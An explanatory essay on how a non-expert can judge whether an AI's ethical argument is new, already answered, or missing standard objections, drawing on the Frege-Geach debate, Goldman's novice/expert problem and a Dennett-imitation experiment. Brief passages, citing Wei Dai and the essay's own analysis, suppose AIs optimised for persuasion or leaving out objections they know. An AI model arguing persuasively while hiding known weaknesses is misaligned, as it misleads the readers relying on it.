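# Judging whether an AI's ethical argument is new or already answered, without knowing the philosophical literature

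## What the judge has to decide

When a moral philosopher defends a position, critics publish objections, defenders reply, and the critics sharpen their objections. After some decades, even a narrow question has a long record of these exchanges. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have been trained on a great deal of this writing and can produce fluent ethical arguments of their own. These arguments can all read equally well, but some restate a position whose weaknesses philosophers pointed out long ago, and others defend a respectable position without mentioning its best-known difficulties. Occasionally, one may contain something new.

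The judge is someone who reasons well but must assess an AI's ethical argument without deep knowledge of the literature on the question. The judge might be an editor with an unsolicited essay or an engineer who has to grade a model's answers. A standard objection is one that specialists expect any serious defence of a position to answer. The state of the debate is the chain of claims, objections, replies and counter-replies that the literature on a question has reached so far. Specialists know both for their own field, but the judge starts without knowing either.

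### Three verdicts

The judge may conclude that the argument repeats a position that has already been answered, that it omits standard objections, or that it adds something new. More than one of these can be true of the same essay, since an author with a new idea may still ignore a standard objection. The judge needs very different knowledge to reach each conclusion.

To show that an argument repeats an answered position, the judge needs one earlier text that makes the same argument and one published objection that the AI has not addressed. A position that is "answered" in this sense may still be true, and its defenders may have since replied to the objection. The hard part is recognising the same argument when two authors express it in quite different terms.

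An omission is a failure to answer a standard objection, whether or not the essay uses its usual name. The judge can't learn the standard objections from the essay alone, so they have to know them already and then read closely enough to see whether the AI answered them. An essay on duties to future generations may answer the non-identity problem (a puzzle about choices that determine who will exist) without using the phrase, while another may mention the phrase in passing and leave the problem unanswered. The judge needs to find only one unanswered objection to conclude that there is an omission, but would need a complete list of standard objections to conclude that there are none.

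The verdict that an argument adds something requires the most evidence, because it is a claim about everything anyone has written. A single earlier version of the argument would refute it. Finding no earlier version doesn't prove it, since the search may have missed the book that contains one.

This last verdict depends on a distinction that Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, drew in *The Creative Mind* (1990). An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, as when a schoolchild works out unaided that there can be no largest prime number. An idea is H-creative (historically creative) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Historical novelty here means newness in this second sense.

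The judge's own surprise does not show that an argument is new, because someone who does not know the literature has met few of its arguments, and old ones will seem fresh. It is hard to establish whether an argument is new even to the AI that makes it, because developers train these systems on much of what philosophers have published, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the AI worked an argument out or recalled it. Being historically new is also not a merit in itself, since a new argument can be mistaken. To add something, an argument has to advance the debate, for example with a reply that specialists did not already have.

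### Why the question has come up

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and AI safety, has raised the underlying worry for years. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argued that a good long-term future depends on correctly answering many philosophical questions that people find hard. In the discussion under that post, he said that one of two promising technical approaches was to understand philosophical reasoning well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

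Dai put the problem of recognition most plainly in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, which he wrote when image generators still drew people with four or six fingers. He found that several explanations for the bad hands also fit philosophy: good training data is scarce, much of the data labelled "philosophy" is unhelpful, and philosophy makes up a small share of all training data. But hands were easier to fix, because developers get quick feedback when anybody can see that a hand is wrong, and they can photograph more hands if they need them. Dai found no comparable remedy for philosophy. Nobody can quickly produce more good examples, nobody has a good explicit account of the principles, and it is not easy to tell how well an AI is doing. He later remarked that AI-drawn hands had improved a lot, as one would expect from his analysis.

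A commenter under the essay on hands objected that people should easily notice an AI's philosophical incompetence and would then decline to hand power to it. The commenter added that if evaluation is the obstacle, philosophy is only one case among many, alongside economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai answered that societies can probably recover from bad economic policies. He feared that developers or users would optimise AIs for persuasion, and that people would not know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. Their main disagreement is about whether people can recognise bad philosophy. The judge faces a narrower question, which is whether someone who has never heard of an objection can notice that an argument leaves it unanswered.

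Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gave a more hopeful account in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). He treats philosophy as the way people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to learn to do this eventually, and worries more about whether they will do it in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He concedes to the pessimists that ethical reasoning is hard to evaluate, because forecasters eventually learn whether they were right but ethicists never do, and agreement among ethicists is a poor substitute. Even so, he thinks researchers can collect first-rate examples of philosophical reasoning, recruit the best human evaluators (who can often assess reasoning they could not have produced), use AIs to help supervise other AIs, and study how a model arrives at its answers.

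In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai doubted that tools which depend on slow and expensive human judgement, without a trustworthy foundation, would solve the problem. An AI might look philosophically competent and still lack important parts of human philosophy. He added that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much philosophers disagree, even within a single tradition. If specialists disagree this much, the judge has no single expert answer to mark the AI's essay against.

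The most optimistic of these accounts is *Can AI do philosophy?*, a personal guest post that Forethought published in 2026 and that doesn't represent the organisation's position. In it, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, gives odds of perhaps 60% that AI systems able to settle major moral questions correctly are possible in principle. He places current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. His main practical proposal rests on the claim that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last half-century, was very good, though hardly any of them could write at his level. So human philosophers could grade AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are, those AIs could grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would mark the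 quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with its conclusion. Adelstein allows that, at some level, recognising good philosophy might stop being easier than producing it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, was sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to.

The ladder may work higher up, but it starts with people who know the literature. A trained philosopher who admires Parfit also knows whom Parfit was answering, and probably relies on that knowledge when rating him. Bentham's Bulldog gives no reason to think that a reader without that knowledge can rate him as well. The judge faces the same difficulty as any outsider assessing an expert, and in ethics no later event settles who was right.

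### What mistakes cost

A wrong acceptance happens when the judge treats an argument as sound or new even though specialists have a well-known objection to it. The damage is usually limited. Carlsmith points out that people constantly get philosophical questions wrong, from everyday judgements about honesty to the most heated political disputes, and still get by. These mistakes can do serious harm, but he considers them catastrophic only when they set humanity on a wrong course more or less permanently, because institutions lock in an answer or nobody corrects it for a long time. His examples are early decisions about space colonisation and about global governance after very capable AI arrives. The harm from a wrong acceptance therefore depends heavily on what people do with the argument and whether they can undo it. An editor who prints an argument that has already been answered can print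 a rejoinder next month, but a developer who trains a model to prefer such arguments will find the mistake harder to correct.

A wrong rejection is harder to notice. The judge dismisses a good argument because its conclusion sounds odd or because it resembles one that philosophers have supposedly refuted. Ethical arguments sometimes show that a common practice is wrong, and dismissing such an argument leaves the practice in place. Adelstein's interview with Forethought also discussed the risk that people will collectively select against moral reasoning whose results seem weird to them, which could lock in something mediocre. A judge who guards only against wrong acceptance will tend to reject good arguments, because rejecting everything unfamiliar is a reliable way to avoid accepting a bad argument.

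### The Frege-Geach objection

Whether philosophers have refuted an ethical position is rarely a simple fact, so the judge can't safely avoid both mistakes by saying the position was refuted long ago. The debate about expressivism shows why.

Expressivism is a theory of what moral sentences mean. According to expressivists, somebody who says "Tormenting the cat is bad" is expressing an attitude, roughly disapproval of tormenting the cat, rather than describing the act as having a property, badness. The view is attractive because it doesn't require mysterious moral facts and it explains the link between calling an act bad and being moved to avoid it.

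Peter Geach, a British philosopher, pressed the classic objection in papers of 1960 and 1965. He took the central point from the logician Gottlob Frege: a sentence can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. His example runs roughly like this:

1. If tormenting the cat is bad, then getting your little brother to torment it is bad.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment it is bad.

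The inference is valid. Asserting premise 2 expresses disapproval of tormenting the cat, and expressivists say that this is what the sentence means. But someone with no opinion about cats can accept premise 1, which is a conditional, without disapproving of anything. If "tormenting the cat is bad" means different things in the two premises, the argument is ambiguous and fails, as it would if "bank" meant a lender in one line and a riverside in the next. Expressivists therefore must explain what moral sentences mean inside "if", "not" and "or", and why it is inconsistent to accept both premises and reject the conclusion.

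Simon Blackburn replied in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that the conditional expresses an attitude towards attitudes. Someone who asserts premise 1 disapproves of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of tormenting the cat but not disapproving of getting one's brother to do it. A person who accepts both premises but doesn't disapprove of involving the brother therefore has the combination he disapproves of. Critics, including Crispin Wright, answered that this is a moral failing rather than a logical one, because people often do things they disapprove of without contradicting themselves. In 1988 Blackburn offered a different account, which starts from what a speaker commits to by accepting a conditional.

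Allan Gibbard took another route in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He paired each way the world might be, *w*, with each complete system of norms, *n*, and identified the content of a sentence with the set of pairs ⟨*w*, *n*⟩ at which it holds. Let *C* be the set of pairs at which tormenting the cat is bad, and *B* the set at which getting your brother to do it is bad. The content of premise 2 is *C*. Premise 1 holds wherever the cat sentence fails or the brother sentence holds, so its content is ¬*C* ∪ *B*. The pairs that satisfy both premises are

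*C* ∩ (¬*C* ∪ *B*) = *C* ∩ *B*,

and all of them lie in *B*, the content of the conclusion. The inference comes out valid, and the moral sentence contributes the same set, *C*, wherever it occurs.

Nobody disputes the set theory. Critics asked what entitles an expressivist to it. If the meaning of a moral sentence comes from a state of mind, the expressivist has to say which state of mind goes with ¬*C*, and why that state conflicts with the one that goes with *C*. Nicholas Unwin sharpened the point with negation around 1999. Take "Anna thinks that lying is wrong". A speaker can insert "not" in three places:

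- Anna does not think that lying is wrong.
- Anna thinks that lying is not wrong.
- Anna thinks that not lying is wrong.

"Anna disapproves of lying" can be negated in only two ways: Anna does not disapprove of lying, and Anna disapproves of not lying. Neither means that Anna thinks lying is permissible. An expressivist can add a second attitude, tolerance, but must then explain why disapproving of an act is inconsistent with tolerating it, which was the original question.

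In *Being For* (2008), Mark Schroeder repaired the programme before assessing it as a whole. On his version, to think lying wrong is to be *for blaming for* lying. The extra structure supplies the missing place, so Anna can be for *not* blaming for lying. Being for blaming and being for not blaming then clash the way an intention to go clashes with an intention to stay. Schroeder then had to extend the treatment to ordinary descriptive sentences, because speakers mix them freely with moral ones. The extension committed expressivists to a string of implausible claims about language in general. He concluded that expressivism is coherent, deserves to be taken seriously, and is probably false. Derek Baker and Jack Woods argued in 2015 that Schroeder had set the wrong standard, because different attitudes can clash even when their contents are consistent, and expressivists may rely on such clashes.

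An AI might write three different essays in defence of expressivism. The first praises the theory for its economy but omits a standard objection, that expressivism struggles to explain what moral sentences mean after "if". The second raises this objection and answers it by appealing to disapproval of combinations of attitudes. It presents the answer as its own, although Blackburn gave it in 1984, and it doesn't address Wright's reply. The third proposes an attitude unlike any in Blackburn, Gibbard or Schroeder and shows how negation works for it, so it might add something. A judge who knows only that "Geach refuted expressivism" would reject all three.

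### From "refuted" to a verdict the judge can check

David Lewis, among the most influential metaphysicians of the late twentieth century, wrote in the introduction to the first volume of his *Philosophical Papers* (1983) that philosophical theories are hardly ever refuted conclusively, though he allowed that Gödel and Gettier might have done it. He held that a theory survives its refutation, but that its defenders must accept something unwelcome to keep it. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, in *David Lewis's Place in the History of Late Analytic Philosophy*, quote his 1994 remark that philosophical arguments "are never incontrovertible—well, hardly ever". They also cite a 1991 letter in which he complained that it is too easy to force a draw in philosophy.

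Survey figures support his claim, even for one of his exceptions. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs are true by luck, and who therefore seem not to have knowledge. Textbooks commonly present his cases as refuting the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 23.6% of those who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey still accepted or leaned towards that theory.

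Expressivism has also survived. In the same survey, 109 philosophers, or 10.6% of those who answered a question on the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards it, and 8.2% favoured it alone. On a broader question, 20.7% favoured non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism, while 69.3% favoured its rival, cognitivism. These are minority positions, but between them they have hundreds of professional adherents. Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the survey, and those who did may differ from the rest.

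The figures also don't show that support for the view is declining. *What Philosophers Believe*, a summary of the results on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists a move towards non-cognitivism among the largest shifts in people who took both the 2009 and 2020 surveys. Most shifts in that group were under two percentage points, so a shift could be among the largest and still be small. A count of opinions is also weak evidence about who is right. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends towards the truth, and they do not offer their results as a guide to it. But they note that philosophers appeal to the distribution of opinion when they argue about which views deserve to be taken seriously. A judge can use the survey in the same way, to learn that "nobody believes this any more" is false.

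"Long refuted" is therefore a poor verdict for a judge to return. To establish it, the judge would have to follow the chain to its end and decide who won, which specialists with decades of reading have not agreed on. The judge can reach a more modest verdict, that *objection O is standard and this text does not answer it*, and can check the two parts separately. Reference works that present O as a main difficulty are evidence that it is standard. Better evidence is that defenders of the position devote chapters to it, as Blackburn and Gibbard did with Geach's inference, and as Schroeder did in his repaired expressivism. The judge can check whether the text answers O by reading the text, and anyone who disagrees can point to the passage that answers it.

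The form also works for an essay that does reply to the objection. If an AI answers Geach with Blackburn's reply about combinations of attitudes, the judge replaces O with Wright's counter-reply. The judge then finds that the text answers the embedding problem but not the charge that it mistakes a moral failing for a contradiction. The AI or a human defender can contest this finding by supplying the missing reply or by arguing that specialists no longer expect one. The judge does not have to decide whether expressivism is true.

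## What a careful reader can tell from the argument alone

A judge who has only the essay can check whether it answers a particular objection, but not whether that objection is standard in the philosophical literature. The judge can still find faults in the argument by reading it closely.

### Faults that need no reading list

A reader can find many faults in an argument just by checking its logic carefully. Suppose an AI argues that we have a reason to avoid acts that cause suffering, that picking wild mushrooms causes none, and that we therefore have no reason to leave them alone. The conclusion doesn't follow, because there can be other reasons to leave them alone. For example, they might belong to a neighbour.

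Shifts of meaning are harder to spot, but a reader can also find them from the text alone. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. A reader who has read nothing about Mill may notice that "visible" means "able to be seen", while "desirable" usually means "worth desiring". Mill's defenders reply that he offered desire as evidence of value, not as its definition, so the reader has raised a real question but may not have refuted him.

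Finding a counterexample takes imagination more than knowledge of the literature. If an essay rests on the principle that it is always wrong to operate on people without their consent, the judge can ask about an unconscious patient with a burst appendix. The AI then has to narrow the principle, and the judge can check whether the rest of the argument still follows from the narrower version.

A careful reader can also notice when an AI has stated an objection weakly. An AI defending animals might describe its opponents as people who think animals don't matter because they can't talk. The reader can ask what an intelligent person with that view would say, perhaps that moral duties come from agreements, and that we owe them only to beings who can make agreements. If the AI's reply works only against the weak version, its argument has a fault.

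The judge still can't tell whether the AI chose the strongest objections or whether its argument is new, because both depend on other texts. Suppose two philosophers wrote the same defence of expressivism word for word, one in 1990 and the other last year. The 1990 author could hardly have answered Unwin's point about negation, which appeared about nine years later, but last year's author omitted a standard objection. Only the 1990 essay could have been original, even though the two texts are identical.

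### Signs of omission

Some features of a text do suggest that an objection is missing. Each is a reason to look further, and each can mislead.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The essay raises no objections | A serious defence usually answers some | The author may have narrowed the claim until the usual objections no longer apply |
| The usual name of an objection is missing | The author may not have considered it | The argument may answer the objection in other words |
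| Every objection gets a short and complete reply | Difficult objections usually leave something unresolved | Some objections really are easy to answer |
| The premise that matters most gets the least defence | Critics tend to attack there | Specialists on all sides may accept the premise |
| The objections come from unnamed "critics" | The author may have invented a weak opponent | An AI can add names without adding substance, and an unnamed objection may be the strongest |
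| The author admits no cost | Defenders of a philosophical theory usually have to accept something unwelcome | An AI can add a routine concession that does its argument no harm |

Two AIs might each write an essay arguing that well-off people must give most of their income to the very poor. A standard objection is that a morality this demanding leaves people no room for lives of their own. The first AI replies to four other objections: that charities waste money, that governments steal it, that aid creates dependence, and that other donors will step in. It never discusses how much morality can require of anyone. The second AI never uses the word "demanding", but it argues that people's own projects have moral weight, compares that weight with a stranger's life, and works out how much giving remains obligatory. Only the second essay answers the standard objection, but a judge who counts objections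 will prefer the first, and one who searches for the word "demanding" will fail the second.

A judge learns more by asking which premise each objection targets. The four easy objections are all reasons to doubt that giving works. If they succeeded, they would show that donors should help in some other way, but they would not refute the principle that people must make large sacrifices for strangers. A judge can notice that nobody in the essay has challenged this principle and start looking for objections to it.

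### Judging the author instead of the argument

People who cannot assess an argument often assess whoever is making it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks when a novice can do this reasonably. His novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to decide between them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, including their criticisms of each other; the agreement of other experts; third-party appraisals, including formal credentials; the experts' interests and biases; and their track records.

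A novice can get direct or indirect justification from the arguments. He has direct justification if he can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. Goldman thinks this is usually out of reach, partly because the novice doesn't know most of the "defeaters" (considerations that would undermine the argument) or the replies to them. Indirect justification comes from watching the exchange. If one expert rebuts everything her opponent offers and the opponent never rebuts her, the novice can infer that she probably knows more, even if he can't assess the rebuttals. Goldman treats quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without having the knowledge. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it.

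An AI's essay gives the judge little of this indirect evidence. Winning an exchange is a sign of knowledge because the opponent is also trying to win. When one AI writes the thesis, the objections and the replies, it also chooses the opponent's moves, so it will win however much it leaves out. Fluency is an even weaker sign than in Goldman's courtroom, because a language model writes fluently whether or not it has a good reply.

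Goldman's point about agreement is mathematical. Let *H* be the disputed claim, and let *X* and *Y* be the events that two experts believe it. Their joint testimony supports *H* to the degree given by

[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | ¬*H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, ¬*H*)].

The bracket on the left is the weight of *X* alone. If *X* has a 60% chance of believing *H* when *H* is true and a 30% chance when it is false, that weight is 2. If *Y* follows *X* 80% of the time whether or not *H* is true, the bracket on the right equals 1 and *Y* adds nothing. If *Y* follows *X* 80% of the time when *H* is true but only 40% of the time when it is false, the joint weight doubles to 4. To add weight, *Y* therefore has to be better than chance at noticing when *X* is wrong.

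David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are worthless in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion might add something, for example if he chose his guru well. It is harder to see what a judge gains by asking a second run of the same AI to confirm that its essay is complete, because it may well overlook the same objections again.

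Test scores and philosophers' ratings of AI models are roughly like credentials. In Goldman's account, a credential shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's mastery of the field. A good rating for a model would help, but it describes the model's usual performance, and the judge needs to know about one essay.

Evidence about an arguer's interests carries over better to AIs. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI earns no fee, but its developer wants satisfied customers, and the person who wrote the prompt may have asked for a defence of a particular conclusion. A judge who sees that request in the prompt has good reason to expect the AI's objections to the conclusion to be mild. That is a reason to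 examine the argument more closely, but it doesn't help the judge find where the argument is weak.

Goldman considers track records the novice's best source of evidence about expertise. His example is the prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only specialists can assess it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to check it. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown expertise that a novice can verify. No later event will let a novice check a claim about what we owe to strangers in this way. An AI could still build a different kind of record through a known-answer test, in which a developer measures how often it answers the standard objections on questions where specialists have already listed them. The judge would need specialists to set up the test, and a good record on well-studied questions would be weaker evidence of how the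 AI handles an obscure one.

According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Goldman and his successors chose to assess the speakers because novices, who have less training than the experts, are unlikely to succeed in assessing the issue themselves. When the author is an AI, most of the evidence about the speaker is missing too, so the reader has to go back to assessing the argument.

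### Recognising good moral reasoning

Ethics may be a field in which only people who already reason well can tell who else does. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018), Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test they can use to identify its experts and it has no links to another field that offers such a test. Particle physics meets only the first condition. Most people can't check a particle physicist's work, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors run. Nguyen thinks morality is plausibly a cognitive island, though he doesn't argue the point at length. His reasons are that an immoral person would not recognise good moral advice and that no other field seems to depend on the results of ethics.

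Michael Cholbi had concluded from similar premises that anyone who can identify a good moral adviser doesn't need one. Nguyen answers that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. Most people are partial experts, who can recognise some good reasoning and still have something to learn. In one of his cases, an academic adviser keeps challenging a student's considered views with new arguments. The student usually comes to see that the adviser's arguments are better than his own, and because this keeps happening, he has reason to rate the adviser above himself.

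If an AI's arguments repeatedly improve a judge's own views, that is some evidence that the AI reasons well. But the judge is like a student who learns about his adviser from the arguments the adviser brings up. An adviser who always withheld the strongest objection to his own position could make the same impression.

In another of Nguyen's cases, a friend shares the narrator's moral intuitions and explains them far better than he can, which he takes as a sign that she has a deeper understanding. This inference is less reassuring with an AI, because chatbots are very good at putting a user's half-formed view into clear prose, and they can do the same for the opposite view. A user who takes this as a sign of understanding may end up in what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber, in which people pick advisers by their own judgment, use those advisers to check their own beliefs, and have no other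 check. Even a diligent, honest person whose moral sense is badly mistaken will choose advisers who make it worse.

The judge's task is narrower than finding a moral guide, and part of it doesn't require skill in ethics. Goldman distinguishes the primary questions of a field from secondary questions about the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent researchers make of them. Whether we may eat animals is a primary question, while whether specialists expect a defence of meat-eating to answer a particular objection is a secondary one. Someone new to ethics can look up the correct answer to the second question, though recognising the objection when the AI has put it in other words still takes some philosophical skill. People who disagree about eating animals can also agree on what the literature contains, whereas Nguyen thinks no such agreement is possible on who the moral experts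 are.

### How much the unread literature should count

Until the judge looks up that literature, it is a large body of evidence that the judge knows about but hasn't read. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argued in *The Significance of Unpossessed Evidence* (2015), and again in *Knowing Our Limits* (2019), that knowing about such unread evidence should itself lower people's confidence. In one of his cases, a woman who believes that free will is compatible with determinism walks through a library. She once studied a dozen articles and a couple of books on the question, and on the shelves she sees several dozen more, some with arguments against her view.

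One version of Ballantyne's argument runs as follows:

1. If I have reason to think that I have very likely missed defeaters for a belief, then I have a defeater for that belief, unless something cancels it.
2. I have reason to think that I have very likely missed some.
3. Nothing cancels this defeater.
4. So I have an uncancelled defeater for the belief.

A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews writes that there is probably counterevidence that people who are not serious experts could not satisfactorily dismiss. Readers sometimes have a specific reason to discount what they haven't read, as in the reviewer's example of nicotine addiction research paid for by tobacco companies, but often they don't.

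The amount of unread literature can't support the second premise by itself. Most people who believe that the heart pumps blood have read almost no cardiology, and they have no reason to expect a refutation in the rest. The premise becomes plausible when competent people have read the literature and think it counts against the belief, as is usually the case on disputed ethical questions. A judge who finds a defence of expressivism convincing should expect serious objections in the literature, because most philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey favoured the rival view.

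Ballantyne also argues that people can doubt whether the evidence they have met is a fair sample of what exists, meaning one drawn so that every sample of the same size was equally likely. In ethics nobody would want such a sample, because twelve articles chosen at random would mostly be mediocre. A reader would learn more from twelve recommended by specialists on opposing sides. But the worry about selection does apply to an AI's essay, because the AI chose which objections to include. The judge can't tell whether it chose them because they were strong or because it had replies ready.

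In 1973, Gilbert Harman described people who lack knowledge because of evidence they don't possess. Some epistemologists use these classic thought experiments to argue that such evidence can also make a belief unjustified. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, replies that Harman thought of them as Gettier cases, in which a belief is justified and true but isn't knowledge, and would have rejected the stronger claim. On Harman's view, then, a judge might reasonably believe that an essay has no omissions and still not know it, which is little reassurance to an editor who has to vouch for the essay.

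Ballantyne's argument also applies to rejection. A judge who has found what looks like a fatal objection hasn't read the replies to it, and for the same reason should hold back from rejecting the argument. Ballantyne's argument gives no figure for how far confidence should fall, which depends on how likely it is that a search has missed a serious objection.

### Learning to talk like a specialist

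A judge who can't read everything might instead learn how specialists think by talking to them. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff, hold that people can understand a field well enough to make sound technical judgements without practising it, as long as they have spent enough time talking with people who do. They call this interactional expertise. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* recounts how Collins acquired it during a long stay among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught physicists enough about noise to build 4-kilometre detectors. Collins got his argument from a disaffected LIGO scientist, and he could follow Barish's answer that much of the improvement would come from the greater length itself.

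In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) state the strongest form of their claim as a conjecture that, in principle, no test in language alone could distinguish a full practitioner from someone who has learned only to talk like one. They test it with imitation games, in which a practitioner questions people and tries to identify the impostors. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that people well socialised in a group's language were indistinguishable from its practitioners. Collins and Evans say they didn't really believe the conjecture when they began testing it with blind people in 2007, and were surprised not to find its limit. They allow that it may be wrong. It is also hard to test, because researchers have to show that the people who passed had learned from language alone.

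If they are right, someone can become a competent judge without years of practice, but the alternative is slow. Collins had spent several years among the physicists by the time he argued with Barish, and he and Evans suspect that the ability fades without continued contact. Reading is a poor substitute for conversation. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their classification of expertise, lists knowledge from a field's publications as a lower grade that may miss what matters to people in the field, and a judge needs to know what matters to them to recognise a standard objection. In philosophy, the alternative also avoids less of the practice, since most of what philosophers do is argue, and someone who could argue like a moral philosopher in every respect would be close to being one.

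The account may also suit ethics less well than physics. According to a critical review in American Scientist, it makes sense when one specialty is clearly the relevant one but works less well when several compete. A judge who had spent years among followers of Kant would know which objections they expect an author to answer, but might not recognise the ones that utilitarians care about.

The imitation game proves too little when the author is an AI. In the 1990s Collins held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not be socialised. Language models have since learned to converse fluently from text, without anything like his years among the physicists. An AI trained on philosophy may well have absorbed the standard objections along with the vocabulary, but it can still leave out an objection it knows when asked to write a persuasive essay. Passing as a specialist also doesn't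 show that the author is right. In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups*, Collins defines expertise as socialisation into a group, so an expert can be wrong.

### Rediscovering the objections

The best case for the unaided judge is that anyone can find good objections in ethics. A novice can't work out the evidence about noise in a detector just by thinking, but an ethical objection usually needs only a principle, an imagined case and some attention to what words mean, and the judge has all of these. Different people also find the same objections. W. D. Ross made a point similar to Geach's about moral sentences inside "if" in 1939, before Geach did, and John Searle published his own version in 1962. If an objection is obvious enough for several people to find it separately, a strong reasoner with a few hours to think might find it too. The judge doesn't need to survey the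 field, only to find what is wrong with one argument.

A judge can read the thesis and premises, stop before the AI's discussion of objections, and write down everything that seems wrong. The order matters because reading the AI's objections first will shape the judge's own list. Any objection that appears only on the judge's list is worth putting to the AI, whether or not a philosopher has published it, because the argument has a gap if the AI has no good reply.

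Ross, Geach and Searle were professional philosophers, though, and they found only the first objection. Unwin's point about negation appeared almost forty years after Geach's first paper, even though it uses nothing more technical than the word "not" and able specialists had been working on the problem throughout. A judge who thinks of Geach's objection in an afternoon therefore has no reason to expect to think of Unwin's soon after. The objections that come to mind quickly are also the ones an AI is most likely to have answered, so if a judge's list of objections closely matches the ones the AI answered, this may show only that both lists contain the easy ones.

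A judge who rediscovers a powerful objection may also wrongly reject the position. The judge can't tell from the essay whether defenders of the position answered the objection decades ago, or whether the AI left it out because specialists no longer take it seriously. The judge can fairly ask the AI for a reply, but shouldn't yet conclude that the position has failed. We would need experiments to learn how often real readers find the important objections by themselves. Even a very good reader who finds nothing wrong has learned only that the argument survives the objections he or she could think of.

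## How readers and editors have fared with AI-written philosophy

Since 2022, researchers have run experiments on readers of AI-written philosophy, and journal editors have described the AI-written papers they receive. Most of this evidence concerns whether people can tell that an AI wrote a text, or how good they think it is. Someone judging an AI's argument also needs to know whether it repeats an old argument or leaves a standard objection unanswered. A reader can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others.

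### Imitating Daniel Dennett

The best-documented experiment is older than ChatGPT. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, extra training on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten questions, and he wrote answers of 40 to 122 words. They then asked the model the same questions and kept four answers to each, about as long as Dennett's, without picking the ones that sounded best.

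Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also rated how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exactly). Most of the ordinary participants had never heard of Dennett, so they looked for the answer by a human philosopher and rated how much each one resembled what a real philosopher might say.

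| Readers | Number | Correct guesses | Average rating of Dennett's answers | Average rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary online participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The researchers had expected the specialists to be right at least 80% of the time. The blog readers, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy, did about as well as the specialists. The ordinary participants are the most similar to someone judging an argument without knowing the literature, since nearly all had a university degree but two-thirds had never taken a philosophy class. They did not score significantly better than chance.

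These scores measure how well people recognise an author, which they can sometimes do without understanding the argument. The specialists did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Some participants noticed that Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames.

When asked whether humans have free will, Dennett replied that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them has it. Only eight of the 25 specialists picked this answer as his. Eleven chose a machine answer that distinguished several types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that this distinction is a standard talking point of compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if physical forces determine everything they do, and that Dennett was a prominent compatibilist.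 The machine answer was tempting because it sounded like his known position. Familiarity is a reason to attribute an answer to a particular author, but it is also a reason to doubt that an argument is new.

Only five specialists chose Dennett's own answer to the question of whether a robot could have beliefs, apparently because it seemed to conflict with his early work. Dennett later said he wished he had added a sentence explaining that even chess computers are agents of a very limited sort. The specialists may well have noticed the omission, but in this experiment that led them to the wrong answer.

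The researchers also checked whether the model had copied Dennett. They compared the model's 3,240 words of answers with about two million words of his writing and found 21 matching strings of six or more words. Most were stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". A plagiarism checker found no passages similar to the training texts. These results are good evidence that the wording was new, but not that the arguments were. The compatibilist answer passed both checks, although philosophers had long made the same point.

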